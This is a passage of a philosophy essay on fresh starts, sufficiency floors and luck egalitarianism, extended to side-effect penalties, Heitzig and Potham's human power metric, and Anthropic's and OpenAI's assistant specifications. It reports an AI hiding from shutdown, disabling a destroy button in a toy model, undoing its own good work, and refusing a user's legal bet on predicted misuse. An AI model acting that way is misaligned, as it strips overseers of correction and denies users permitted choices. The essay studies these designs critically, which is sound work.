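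In their example, as Albertsen retells it, everyone has 300 units and spends 150 in each of two periods. Half the population lives healthily throughout. The rest live unhealthily in the first period, and half of these then regret it. The economists measure a person's position as her initial resources minus whatever she spent on activities she now considers worthless, which leaves the regretful with 150 and everyone else with 300. They would tax everyone 30 in the first period and offer a cheque for 120 to people who had lived unhealthily. The cheque pays only for healthy activities, so it is worthless to anyone without regrets. Everyone ends up with 270.

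Albertsen then changes the example so that some of the regretful spent 200 in the first period instead of 150. Their measured position falls to 100, so they can claim more than people who wasted less. He also adds a third period, with 100 units for each person. Some people regret their unhealthy start, receive a cheque, live healthily for one period and then decide that they liked the old life better. They now regard the healthy period as wasted, so they are entitled to a second cheque. By the end everyone's position is again equal, at 260, but the people who changed their minds twice have spent 420 units and everyone else 260.

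He concludes that a policy meant to stop people's past choices from limiting their own opportunities lets those choices limit other people's opportunities. This is a good objection to the measure. He suggests counting money spent under old preferences at half its value, which would shrink the transfers but, as he says, bring the proposal closer to luck egalitarianism. A floor of capabilities avoids both results without that adjustment, because a person's claim depends on what she lacks now. Someone who wasted 200 and someone who wasted 150 get access to the same room and the same doctor, however often they change their minds.

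Fresh starts are still useful above the floor. One of Calo-Blanco's examples is society's help for people who dropped out of school and later want to finish their studies. Only people who want the qualification are likely to sit through the classes, which discourages others from faking regret. His other example, a health service that treats everyone in bad health regardless of lifestyle, looks more like a floor, since treatment doesn't depend on whether patients regret their choices.

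### One payment or many

Ben's 100,000 resembles a real proposal by the law professors Bruce Ackerman and Anne Alstott. In *The Stakeholder Society* (1999), they suggested that the United States give every citizen 80,000 dollars in early adulthood, to spend as they chose. An annual wealth tax of 2 per cent would pay for it at first, and recipients who could afford to would repay the money when they died.

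Some 21-year-olds might waste the stake. Ackerman and Alstott proposed paying it in four yearly instalments and denying free control of it to people who had not finished high school. They also proposed a flat pension for every citizen in old age. The stake would improve Ben's start but give him no floor in middle age. If he gambled away each instalment as it arrived, then for the forty years or so until his pension began he would depend on whatever else the welfare state offered.

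The same money could provide a regular income. If 80,000 dollars earned 5 per cent a year, it would pay Ben about 333 dollars a month indefinitely, and he could never gamble away more than one month's payment at a time. This works only if he is not allowed to sell his future payments, since otherwise he could exchange them for a lump sum and gamble that away. A regular income therefore protects him by removing an option, which a defender of lump sums will regard as paternalism. It also makes it harder to pay for a degree or put down a deposit on a house, and nobody can rent a room and pay a doctor on 333 dollars a month.

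Experiments give some reason to think waste is less common than people fear. In a trial that Ryan Dwyer, Jiaying Zhao and colleagues published in 2023, 50 homeless people in the Vancouver area each received a single payment of 7,500 Canadian dollars. Over the following year they spent, on average, 99 fewer days homeless than a comparison group, and they did not spend more on alcohol, drugs and cigarettes. But the researchers had screened out people with severe addiction or psychiatric symptoms, so the trial provides little evidence about the people most likely to lose the money.

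A Denver project compared payment schedules for homeless people. Some participants received $1,000 a month for a year, others received $6,500 at the start and $500 a month afterwards, and a comparison group received $50 a month. After a year, somewhat under half of each group had a home of their own. The front-loaded payments did not obviously lead to waste, but neither schedule clearly did better than $50 a month at getting people housed. In Kenya, Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues gave some villagers a lump sum of about $500 and others the same total in monthly payments over two years. The lump sum did more to help people start and expand businesses.

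Universal grants have been much smaller in practice than the one Ackerman and Alstott wanted. The United Kingdom opened a Child Trust Fund account for every child born between September 2002 and the beginning of January 2011, usually with 250 pounds, and the owners can spend the money on anything from the age of 18. In 2025 the tax authority was still looking for the owners of several hundred thousand matured accounts. Many of these young people presumably did not know they had the money, and none had squandered it. Someone who has never heard of her account has money in her name but lacks the capability it was meant to give her.

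The United States adopted a similar scheme in a tax law of July 2025. The government deposits 1,000 dollars in an investment account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028, and the money generally stays there until the year the child turns 18. After that, rules like those for retirement accounts apply, so early withdrawals usually incur a tax penalty, except for uses such as education or a first home. The oldest of these children turn 18 in 2043, when the deposit will be worth about 2,400 dollars if it grows at 5 per cent a year. That gives them some help at the start of adulthood, but it is too little to show what happens when people lose a sum large enough to live on.

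### Would people take less care?

Moral hazard occurs when people take less care because someone else will bear the loss. Fresh starts are especially prone to it because people can easily fake regret. Fleurbaey found that forgiving policies still differ significantly from unforgiving ones even when people can misrepresent their preferences. For example, a forgiving policy can offer a cheque that pays only for healthy activities, though this also limits what people who regret their choices can do with their second chance.

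Needs are usually easier to check than regret. For example, a doctor can see whether Ben has pneumonia. But a floor can discourage people from being careful if, unlike Ben at 18, they have little to lose. Suppose a cleaner has saved 5,000, her colleague has spent the same on holidays, and both then lose their jobs. If the town charges the cleaner for a room until her savings are gone but gives her colleague one for free, she would have been better off going on holiday too. The town can avoid this by ignoring small savings, but then it pays for more rooms.

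Earnings raise the same problem. Suppose the town tops up everyone's monthly income to 1,000. A man who earns 600 part-time receives 400, and if he quits he receives 1,000, so working adds nothing to his income. His neighbour Dora, who works full time for 1,010, is 10 better off than if she didn't work. A more sensible rule pays 1,000 to people with no earnings and reduces the payment by half of whatever a person earns. The part-time worker then has 1,300 and Dora has 1,505. But the town now pays something to everyone who earns less than 2,000, so the floor costs much more.

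Calo-Blanco reaches a related conclusion about taxes in a society that forgives early choices. In his model, people decide early whether to invest in their skills, and some later regret the decision. The best income tax has marginal rates that rise with income among the lowest earners, because society is willing to pay extra to people who regret ending up at the very bottom.

### Where to put the threshold

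Any threshold can look arbitrary. With a low one, Ben gets soup and a hospital bed, and a sufficientarian who accepts the negative thesis cannot object if some people have barely enough to live on while others inherit millions. Bringing everyone up to a high threshold may take most of society's resources. Giving up the negative thesis makes a low threshold much easier to defend, because other principles can still apply to people above it.

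The threshold also separates people who are almost equally well off, which is why absolute priority gave such odd results in Knight's case of the missing tenth of a unit. Weighted priority reduces this problem but does not remove it. If the threshold is 25 on the wellbeing scale, a small gain for someone at 24 still counts 20 times as much as the same gain for someone at 26.

Several recent writers use more than one threshold. *Rescuing sufficientarianism from itself* defends a view with several levels of capability, and *Sufficiency, Limits, and Multi-Threshold Views* argues that sufficientarians should also accept an upper limit on what anyone may have. Several levels would let society attach different conditions to different goods. Ben could have emergency care and shelter whatever he does, and an ordinary tenancy and some spending money if he is willing to work. Luck egalitarian rules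 could govern everything above that, so he would not get his fortune back. A person who just missed one level would have reached another, so less would depend on exactly where officials drew each line.

### What the prudent pay

Ana's objection to paying for Ben is strongest against a full refund. If one resident in a thousand loses everything in a given year, replacing a loss of 100,000 costs each resident 100. Providing a room and a doctor for 8,000 costs each resident 8, or 80 if ten in a thousand lose everything. The same arrangement would also cover Ana after a lightning strike. She may still resent subsidising a gambler, but 8 a year seems unlikely to seriously limit the life she can lead.

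She could reasonably complain if she paid the same as someone who had inherited a million. Nielsen has argued, against his fellow sufficientarians, that most people think the well-off have greater duties, even in a society where nobody has too little. This is hard to explain if one accepts the negative thesis, that all inequality above the threshold is irrelevant. *Rescuing sufficientarianism from itself* defends several levels as a reply to him. Giving up the negative thesis would be simpler, and would leave society free to tax the heir more heavily because he has more.

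*Why not More Equality?* distinguishes being indifferent to inequality above the threshold from being agnostic about it, and classes Liam Shields, the philosopher who introduced the shift thesis, as an agnostic. Agnosticism might be convenient for a town council, since its members could agree to house Ben without agreeing about inherited wealth. But the council has to raise the 8,000 from someone, and it can't divide the bill between Ana and the heir without taking a view on the inequality between them.

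## Would an AI built to preserve people's options stand by?

A town council that adopts a floor can settle awkward cases as they come up, but the designers of an AI system that maximises a number have to settle many of them in advance, because the system will choose whatever scores best. Several researchers have proposed objectives that preserve options. Most of them were trying to prevent accidents, not writing about justice, but their objectives still determine what a system would do about Ben. The system might have been able to stop his bet, and it might be able to help him at 30.

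An AI that preserves options could do both of these things, one of them or neither, depending on whose options its objective counts and what it compares them with.

### Penalties for what the AI changes

In reinforcement learning, a system learns to choose actions that earn the most reward over time. Designers often leave things they care about out of the reward. If a robot is rewarded only for crossing a room quickly, it will break a vase that stands on the shortest path. Nobody can list everything a robot should leave alone, so some researchers add a general penalty for affecting the world.

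Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) proposed a penalty of this kind, attainable utility preservation, in *Conservative Agency*. The system has auxiliary goals besides its task. For each auxiliary goal i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the system could still collect for that goal if it took action a in situation s. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing.

penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

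adjusted reward = task reward − λ × penalty(s, a) ÷ Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

The designers choose λ, and a larger value makes the system more cautious. The auxiliary goals don't have to resemble anything people care about. Turner and colleagues generated them at random in small grid worlds, and five were enough to stop the system from causing side effects.

Under this formula, doing nothing always has a penalty of zero. Suppose a cleaning robot with three auxiliary goals is working in Ben's flat when Ben, in a temper, throws his only door key towards a drain. If the robot does nothing, the key is lost and the three goals are worth 10, 10 and 4, a total of 24. If it catches the key, they are worth 10, 10 and 10. Catching the key therefore has a penalty of 6, a quarter of that total. With the λ of 0.67 that Turner and colleagues used by default, this lowers the robot's reward by about 0.17. The robot gets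 no reward for catching the key, since its task is cleaning, so it lets the key fall.

The robot would also let the key fall if a gust of wind had blown it out of Ben's hand. Luck egalitarians would want to help in that case, so this objective is harsher than Rakowski's hard line, though it does not single out the careless.

Turner and colleagues penalise increases in a system's attainable rewards, as well as decreases, to discourage it from avoiding shutdown. A system can pursue hardly any goal once its designers switch it off, so one that expects shutdown would increase its attainable rewards by hiding from them. If only decreases counted, hiding would carry no penalty. Counting changes in both directions makes the system easier to correct, but it also increases the penalty for helping people.

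Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) at DeepMind developed an alternative in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. Their penalty is the average reduction in how easily the system can reach each possible state of the world, and increases do not count. The robot would then get no penalty for catching Ben's key, but it would get no reward either, so it still has no reason to catch the key if doing so takes any time away from cleaning.

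*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) points out that both penalties also measure the system's own options. Ben's access to a doctor affects the penalties only if losing it would change what the robot could do. A person could conceivably lose almost everything while the robot's options stay the same.

### What counts as doing nothing

If the comparison with inaction uses the world as it would be had the system never acted at all, the system can have a reason to undo its own good work. Krakovna and colleagues tested this version with a vase that will break when it reaches the end of a conveyor belt. The system earns a reward for taking the vase off. It does so, collects the reward and then puts the vase back, because the vase would have broken without the system, and the system is penalized for as long as the vase stays intact. They called this offsetting.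 An AI that earned a reward for getting Ben out of debt might likewise put him back in afterward.

Turner and colleagues avoided this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. Once the vase is safe on the floor, doing nothing leaves it there. Krakovna and colleagues found that this stepwise comparison removed the incentive to offset under every penalty they tried.

It also requires the system to look ahead, since many actions cause harm later. Suppose Ben asks an AI assistant to send his 100,000 to a bookmaker, and some of the assistant's auxiliary goals depend on the money. If the assistant's model predicts that he will lose it, the transfer gets a penalty, because the money would otherwise have stayed in the bank. If Ben would send it himself a minute later, the penalty almost disappears, because the money would be lost either way. Turner and colleagues' planning agents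 looked at most nine steps ahead, so they would not have counted a later loss.

Stopping an existing service is a worse problem. Suppose the assistant has paid Ben's rent for a year and one month does not. The landlord evicts him, but the assistant gets no penalty because not paying counts as doing nothing. Krakovna and colleagues noticed a related flaw in the case of a car on a winding road. Doing nothing would crash the car, so the system driving it gets no penalty for spilling coffee on the seats. They suggested a better default, such as following the road, but thought it hard to define one that suits every task. For the assistant, the right default is presumably to keep paying, but a designer who chooses that default has decided that the assistant owes Ben something.

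*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on the method by adjusting λ while the system is running, to guarantee a limit on how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run. This should make it easier to set the right degree of caution. The system still compares actions with a chosen baseline action, so a designer who wants it to rescue anyone has to build that in some other way.

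### Penalties for leaving the starting state

Designers could compare the world with how it was when they switched the system on, instead of with what would happen if the system did nothing. The system would then have a reason to prevent losses whoever causes them, including losses that people choose.

Krakovna and colleagues tested side-effect penalties in a toy simulation of a sushi restaurant. A dish moves along a conveyor belt, one square for each action the agent takes, and a hungry human eats it if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it removes the dish from the belt. Eating the sushi moves the world irreversibly away from its starting state. With the starting state as the baseline, both the relative reachability and attainable utility penalties led the agent to take the dish off the belt. Both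 scored 0 on a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. Using inaction as the baseline removed the problem.

If the designers had switched on a system of this kind when Ben was 18, it might have blocked his bet. It would also have had a reason to stop Ana from paying a deposit on a house or eating her lunch, because its objective counts irreversible changes regardless of whether they harm or benefit the person. Ana would lose far more than she would under compulsory insurance, because much of the value of her options comes from being able to use them up.

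A simpler penalty, which measures only whether the system can get back to the starting state, did not lead the agent to interfere with the sushi. This is because the dish moves along the belt whatever the agent does, so the starting state is always out of reach and the penalty is always at its maximum. People grow older, so they can't be returned to their starting state either, and the penalty would give a system no reason to protect Ben from anything. In another test, the penalty did not distinguish between pushing a box into a corner for good and pushing it somewhere recoverable.

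Using the starting state as the baseline also makes the result depend on when the system is switched on. If the designers switch it on when Ben is 30, his destitution is part of the baseline, and the system has no reason to get him out of it. A penalty on absolute changes would even give it a reason to leave him destitute. Starting-gate views also depend on a date in this way, though for them it is Ben's 18th birthday.

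### Raising human power

Inspired by Sen's capability approach, Heitzig and Potham instead propose a human power metric, which measures how many possible goals a person could attain. The AI's objective is to raise this metric over time, so an AI that does nothing while people lose their options scores badly, whoever is to blame.

The calculation starts with a single person h and a single possible goal g, such as having a room to live in. C is h's capability to attain that goal. It equals 1 if she has already attained it. Otherwise,

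C(now) = γ × the expected value of C at the next step

where γ is a number slightly below 1, so that goals further away count for less. If γ is 0.9 and Ben has an even chance of getting a room two steps from now, his C for that goal is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 0.41. The expected value comes from a model of how people actually behave, including their mistakes and their habits. If Ben cannot plan a week, his C is low even when a room is available, so the metric measures something close to Anderson's effective access.

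The next formula combines all of a person's possible goals into her individual power, which Heitzig and Potham measure in bits:

I = log₂ Σ C^ζ

The sum runs over the goals. A person who can choose with certainty among eight goals has log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, which favours reliable options over chancy ones. With ζ = 2, two certain goals give log₂ 2 = 1 bit, while four goals with an even chance each sum to 4 × 0.5² = 1 and give log₂ 1 = 0 bits. Zero is the lowest possible score, because the list must contain at least one goal that the present state satisfies.

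Finally, the aggregate power of everyone is

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

where the sum runs over people and ξ sets how strongly the metric favours those with least. Suppose Ana and Ben each had 3 bits before the bet and ξ is 1. Ben then loses everything and has 0.

| | Ana's bits | Ben's bits | P | Change from after the bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the bet | 3 | 3 | 2.00 | |
| After the bet | 3 | 0 | −0.17 | |
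| One more bit for Ben | 3 | 1 | 0.68 | +0.85 |
| One more bit for Ana | 4 | 0 | −0.09 | +0.08 |
| Unlimited power for Ana | no limit | 0 | 0.00 | +0.17 |

Giving Ben one bit raises P about ten times as much as giving Ana one. Even unlimited power for Ana would be worth less than a single bit for Ben. An AI that maximised P would therefore help Ben first if helping each took similar resources. The formula does not include how he lost his money. If a meteorite had destroyed Ana's savings while Ben kept his, the numbers would be the same with the names swapped. Here the metric differs from Arneson's prioritarianism, which gives less value to helping someone who is at fault, and matches the view of Anderson, who would ask only what Ben lacks.

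### Past fault and future carelessness

The metric ignores past fault, but it does not ignore how careless a person is likely to be in future. The AI's full objective is the long-term version of P, which Heitzig and Potham call L. It adds up power over time and averages over what might happen:

L = −log₂ E[(Σ γᵣᵘ 2^(−ηP))^ρ]

E is the expected value, the sum runs over future steps u, γᵣ sets how much the AI discounts the future, and η and ρ set how strongly it avoids unequal power over time and uncertainty. If ξ, η and ρ are all 1 and the AI doesn't discount the future, each person adds 2^(−I) to a total every period, and the AI tries to keep the expected total low. Ben at 0 bits adds 1 per period, and Ana at 3 bits adds 0.125.

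Suppose the AI can give Ben a room that raises him to 1 bit for ten periods. His addition falls from 1 to 0.5 in each period, a total reduction of 5. If the AI gives him cash instead and he gambles it away after one period, the reduction is only 0.5. Using the same resources to give Ana a fourth bit for ten periods would reduce her addition by a total of 0.625. The AI would therefore give Ben the room rather than help Ana, but it would help Ana first if it could only give Ben cash.

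Ben's carelessness can therefore still count against him, but only as evidence that he will lose what he is given. A blameless man whose illness will undo whatever he receives is treated the same way, and luck egalitarians would object to that. The more serious worry is that someone who repeatedly loses everything he gets has a weak claim under this objective, even though he is destitute each time. In Sobel's wheelchair case, Anderson would let society ask for a show of good faith before it helped again. The AI would decide from its own prediction, and the objective doesn't guarantee Ben a way to prove that prediction wrong.

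### Protecting a person's last bit

Heitzig and Potham prove a result about the least powerful people. Suppose several people have 1 bit of power each, and one of them falls to 0. If k is at most 2^ξ − 1, no gain to k of the others, however large, can make up for the loss. Taking away someone's last bit adds a fixed amount to the sum, and gains to k other people can reduce the sum by only a limited amount because no one's contribution can fall below zero.

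With ξ = 1, k is 1, so Ben's last bit is protected against gains to only one other person. If Ana and Ben have 1 bit each, nothing Ana could gain justifies taking Ben's bit. But if Clara also has 1 bit, and taking Ben's bit would raise Ana and Clara to 3 bits each, P rises from −0.58 to −0.32 and the AI should take it. To protect Ben against gains to 1,023 others, ξ must be 10, and for a million others it must be about 20.

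*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), an earlier version of the work, listed protecting a person's last bit of power among its aims and recommended a ξ of at least 1. The later paper concedes that its axioms about unequal power may seem extreme and defends them by appeal to minimal individual rights. But a ξ of 1 guarantees little in a city, and a ξ of 20 comes close to the absolute priority that Widerquist thought would absorb everything a society had to spare.

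The protected bit may also be trivial. A man whose only choice is between tea and coffee has 1 bit. At ξ = 20, the AI would preserve that choice rather than give any amount of extra power to a million other people who have 1 bit each. Sufficientarians who want to give the worst off high priority usually have needs such as food or medicine in mind.

### Withholding the means of ruin

Before Ben loses anything, the AI has to decide whether to help him take the risk. Heitzig and Potham conjecture, "without formal analysis", that the AI would weigh the power a person gains from a dangerous means against the power he may lose by using it, and would provide the means only if it expected that he most probably would not harm himself. It would be even less willing to provide the means of harming others, since its objective penalizes unequal power.

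An invented case shows how cautious this could be. Ben, with 3 bits, asks the AI to open a betting account. The account would double the number of goals open to him, giving him 4 bits in each of 11 periods, unless he ruins himself after the first and has 0 bits from then on. With the same simple settings as before, the totals are:

- without the account, 11 × 0.125 = 1.375
- with the account and no ruin, 11 × 0.0625 = 0.69
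- with the account and ruin, 0.0625 + 10 = 10.06

The expected totals with and without the account are equal when the chance of ruin is about 7 per cent. Above that, an AI that always chose the best action would refuse. Heitzig and Potham's AI maximises only softly, choosing better actions with higher probability, so it would probably refuse. If Ben meant to stake everything on a coin toss, his chance of ruin would be 50 per cent, well above the threshold.

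Anderson's dilemma is between abandoning people and helping them in a way that insults them. This AI would not abandon Ben, because it would try to restore some of his options after the bet, but it comes closer to insulting him. It refuses him the account because it predicts that he will misuse it. A bank clerk who gave Ben that reason would be telling him roughly what Anderson thought a state tells its citizens when it makes insurance compulsory.

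Heitzig and Potham can answer that the AI does not rank ways of life. It would refuse Ben's account for the same reason it would refuse to help with any other likely cause of ruin, which is to protect his later freedom. Refusing to help is also milder than using force. If Ben can open an account elsewhere, the AI has denied him a service, like a friend who declines to lend him money for a bet. This second answer fails if one AI runs all the banks. Bou-Habib's defence that compulsion protects Ana from the cost of rescuing Ben does not apply, since in the example the AI refuses even if nobody else would pay anything.

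The AI may refuse Ana too. It models how people would behave given each goal they might have, but it forms no beliefs about which goals they have. If Ana and Ben are in the same circumstances and both ask for an account, it would presumably give them the same answer, even though she only wants to bet 10 on a horse once a year. A designer could let the AI learn more about each of them, but it would then have to watch them more closely, and Anderson's complaint about prying would apply.

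Heitzig and Potham did prove a milder result about instructions. If a person sometimes gives the wrong order by mistake, the AI should ask for confirmation and then obey. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a 10 per cent chance of error, it asks once. This suits Ben's bet, because he gets a moment to think and the decision remains his. But the proof assumes an AI that considers only the person's present power, not what happens to him later. The conjecture about self-harm assumes the opposite. So the same formula can produce an AI that checks with Ben and then obeys, or one that refuses him, depending on the value of γᵣ.

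Ben might also want to get rid of an AI that keeps refusing him. Heitzig and Potham analysed a toy case in which a person can pause or destroy the AI but has more power while it is running. For most settings, the AI disables the destroy button, because that loss of power would be permanent. It leaves the pause button working unless it expects her to use it too often or her loss would be too large. In their numerical example, her power is 100 bits with the AI running and 90 with it paused, and the AI allows pausing only if it expects her to press the button less than about one time in eleven. Ben could find it very hard to dismiss a guardian that calculated his interests this way, which seems a stronger reason to worry about paternalism than the refused account.

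### Power as a limit instead of a goal

Heitzig and Potham also consider an AI that serves its user and treats human power only as a constraint. One of their rules permits an action only if people can expect to have at least as much power in the long run as they have now.

Suppose an assistant that works for Ana follows this rule. Before the bet, P is 2, and Ben's ruin would lower it to −0.17. If the assistant could prevent that drop and nothing else would make up for it, it may not stand by. After the bet, P is already −0.17, and leaving Ben where he is keeps it there, so the rule permits doing so. The assistant therefore faces both halves of Anderson's dilemma, because it would have to interfere with Ben's choice before the bet and could ignore him afterwards.

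The cause is again the date of comparison. A rule that L must never fall below its value when the AI began work would require the AI to help Ben recover, if it began before the bet. Heitzig and Potham warn that such a constraint may be impossible to satisfy, for instance if his losses are beyond repair. A designer could instead require that each person always have some minimum power, which would be a sufficiency floor of capabilities. This floor would not depend on a comparison date, but it would need an exception for people whom the AI cannot bring up to it.

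### Which options count?

Suppose Ben has pneumonia and is at 0 bits. The AI can either bring him a doctor, which lets him choose between recovering and staying ill, or give him a voucher for any one of eight flavours of ice cream. If we treat each option as a goal he can reach with certainty, the doctor gives him 1 bit and the voucher gives him 3, so the voucher raises P more on that day's figures.

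The long-term objective corrects this to some extent. If Ben dies of pneumonia he can attain nothing afterwards, so the doctor counts for far more over a few years. The objective corrects less when the good at stake hardly affects later options. A painkiller for a man in his last hours adds few goals to those he can attain, except where pain was keeping him from pursuing others. Yet few people would think his claim to it less urgent than a claim to a choice of desserts.

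Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the count may be distorted because some goals come in many more variations than others. They suggest making every possible state of the world a goal rather than listing fundamental capabilities, partly because such a list is difficult to compile. The count then depends on how finely the AI's model divides the world. An AI whose model distinguishes eight flavours of ice cream but only two states of health would still favour the voucher.

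Anderson and Nussbaum both have such a list, but they have to defend what is on it. Arneson's complaint against Sen applies even more strongly here, because a metric that counts every goal alike gives trekking to the South Pole the same weight as keeping warm. Krakovna and colleagues suggested weighting some states more than others in their penalty and learning the weights from human feedback. Heitzig and Potham mention a similar approach, in which the AI starts without knowing what people want and gradually gives more weight to goals they seem to have. Either change would help Ben get a doctor. But an AI that learned from his behaviour might also conclude that he values the racetrack most.

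### Tests of assistants that empower their users

Heitzig and Potham had not tested their metric on people by August 2026. Each of their worked examples involves one person and a few states, and they call for independent attempts to break the approach. Evidence about Ana and Ben would require a test with at least two people whose interests conflict. Other groups have tested related objectives based on empowerment, an older measure of how much an agent's actions influence what happens next. Empowerment does not refer to goals.

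In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to empower programmers by suggesting code as they write. They reasoned that a programmer has little influence when she types something predictable. A language model estimates how likely each continuation of her program is, and the assistant learns to suggest the longest one whose estimated probability stays above a threshold. It then stops and leaves the next real decision to her, without having to guess what she wants.

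In a study with 18 programmers, 78 per cent said they would rather use this assistant than one that simply offered up to 20 tokens (short pieces of text) at a time. The programmers accepted 8.08 per cent of its suggestions, compared with 6.18 per cent of the other's. It also made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person instead of 333, and they deleted less of what they accepted. They did not find its suggestions significantly more relevant. Ellis and colleagues ran all their experiments on competitive programming problems, where a bad choice can at worst cause a failed test.

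The method makes the assistant stand by when a person makes a decision. That is attractive in a programming tool, but it gives the assistant no reason to respond if the decision is disastrous. Ellis and colleagues suggest that assistants could later take predictable actions on a person's behalf. A habitual gambler's most predictable next action may be another bet. An assistant trained this way might place it for him, because it measures how predictable the choice is and not how many options he will have left afterwards.

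An assistant that empowers one person can also disempower another. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) examined simulated layouts that an assistant shares with its user and a bystander. In 106 of them, maximising the user's empowerment reduced the bystander's. The researchers then had the assistant maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. This increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of those layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. Across all 106, the bystander earned more reward and the user less.

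A simple sum gives no priority to the person with the least. If Ana has 3 bits and Ben has 0, one more bit for either raises the total from 3 to 4, so the assistant would help whichever was easier to help. That will often be Ana, who already has a home, a phone and a bank account. Heitzig and Potham's formula would usually favour Ben, but the experiment suggests that someone else then loses out. A company that sells assistants may be reluctant to offer one that makes its paying user worse off to help a stranger.

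## Minimum help from AI assistants when users choose badly

Developers of today's commercial assistants write long descriptions of how an assistant should behave and train it to fit them, rather than training it to maximise a human power metric. Anthropic and OpenAI have published detailed descriptions. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, rewritten in January 2026, covers its assistant Claude. OpenAI's Model Spec, updated on 29 October 2026, covers the models behind ChatGPT.

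Both documents describe how the developer wants its assistant to behave, which may differ from how it does behave. Anthropic admits that Claude may fall short of the constitution. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI said that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec.

### The right to make a risky choice

Anthropic's position is fairly clear as long as Ben only wants to talk. If a user chooses a legal but very dangerous activity or "a risky personal venture", Claude can express concern but should respect that the decision is the user's. Anthropic also wants Claude to give weight to the user's long-term flourishing, and warns against enabling unhealthy patterns and against moralising.

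The position is less clear when Ben asks Claude to act. Suppose he has lost most of his 100,000 over several years and has 6,000 left, enough for a year's rent. He asks Claude, which has access to his bank account, to stake all of it on one football match through a betting site. Anthropic does not want Claude to do things that could cause severe or irreversible harm, even when asked, and it counts financial harm to users as a harm, which suggests Claude should refuse. But Anthropic also tells Claude to consider whether the person has consented to the risk, and it thinks a financial adviser who moves a client's money into bad investments unprompted is more culpable than one who does so on the client's instructions. This is a reason to go ahead. Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to fixed rules, so Claude has to weigh these points, and Ben cannot know beforehand what it will do.

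OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises the spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty, human agency and care. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage about people who may come to regret what they ask for. If a user wants to send an angry email, the model can point out that he might regret it and help him think. It must not treat its prediction of what he would eventually decide as a decision he has already made. Mowshowitz's summary is that the AI should warn people who are being idiots and then let them be idiots. OpenAI thinks that a model which privately settles what someone "really" wants undermines that person's agency.

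Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes an example from the new Spec in which a user has asked ChatGPT to stop him ordering sweets on impulse. When he later asks for a chocolate dessert, ChatGPT should ask him once whether he wants to make an exception, and order it if he says yes. If he wants cupcakes for his child's class, it should not ask at all. The stakes here are low, so the example does not show what OpenAI would want for Ben's 6,000. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and do not teach the model what to do in hard cases.

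### Help that does not depend on fault

Businesses that build products on Claude, which Anthropic calls operators, can restrict it to their own purposes. A betting company could limit its customer service assistant to questions about accounts. But whatever the operator's instructions, Anthropic wants Claude by default to refer users to emergency services or give basic safety information when someone's life is at risk. If a customer types that he has taken an overdose after a heavy loss, the assistant should therefore tell him whom to call. Anthropic sets no condition about how the danger arose. An assistant following this rule would give an ambulance number to Anderson's negligent driver as readily as to the person he hit.

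Bad behaviour towards the assistant does not cancel this help either. Claude can end a conversation with a persistently abusive user, but Clubic's *Claude ne veut plus que vous lui parliez mal* reports that it may not do so if the user shows signs of crisis and might hurt himself or someone else. Go was less forgiving in his exception for repeat offenders, though the comparison is a little unfair to him, because staying in a conversation costs a company almost nothing.

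OpenAI has a similar rule for users aged 13 to 17. According to CIOL's *ChatGPT Updates Model Rules to Strengthen Teen Safety Online*, the model should guide them towards emergency services or crisis resources when a risk is imminent. The rule depends on the user's age and how imminent the danger is, not on whether the user is to blame.

A user's intentions towards other people do matter. If a user asks how to whittle a knife so that he can kill his sister, Anthropic wants Claude to refuse to give instructions, and accepts that Claude may stay wary for the rest of the conversation. Anderson's guarantee had a similar exception for crime.

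These minimums guarantee little. A phone number is less help than a doctor, and the emergency rule does not cover Ben at 30, who is homeless but in no immediate danger. Claude would still normally help him look for a room, because Anthropic wants it to be useful, but an operator could forbid the subject. Two further defaults limit operators. Claude should always be willing to tell users what it cannot help with, so that they can look elsewhere, and operators may not turn it against users' basic interests. A betting company could stop its assistant from discussing housing, but presumably could not order it to persuade Ben that he has no debts.

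Users can give up some protection. Someone who just wants to vent can tell Claude to stop suggesting professional help, if there are no signs of risk. This is close to Anderson's view that Ben may refuse treatment but cannot sign away the offer of it.

Anthropic also has rules for its business customers. According to Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance*, from 12 November 2026 anyone using Claude for decisions that affect health, finances, livelihoods or essential services must have qualified human oversight and tell the people affected that AI played a part. If a council used Claude to help decide whether Ben had made himself homeless intentionally, an official would have to check the result. The rule governs how the council decides, so the council could still hold his gambling against him.

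### How assistants have responded to people in trouble

There are few studies of how assistants treat people whose troubles are their own doing, and most of them tested models that developers have since replaced. In *Can Large Language Models Address Problem Gambling?*, Kasra Ghaharian and colleagues (2025) turned the nine items of a standard gambling questionnaire into prompts for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. Twenty-three experienced gambling counsellors then compared the answers without knowing which model had written them. Llama's answers got more votes on seven of the nine prompts. The counsellors found strengths in both models' answers, but also some answers that could encourage someone to keep gambling and wording that a troubled reader could easily misunderstand.

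In a smaller test for CNET in 2025, the reporter Jon Reed asked ChatGPT and Google's Gemini for betting tips, then for advice about problem gambling, and then for tips again. Both gave sensible advice about the problem and then recommended another bet. When he opened a new conversation and raised the gambling problem first, the assistants declined to give tips. One reporter's conversations can't establish how often this happens, but they suggest that a user's protection can depend on whether he mentions his problem before he asks for tips, which no theory of responsibility would justify.

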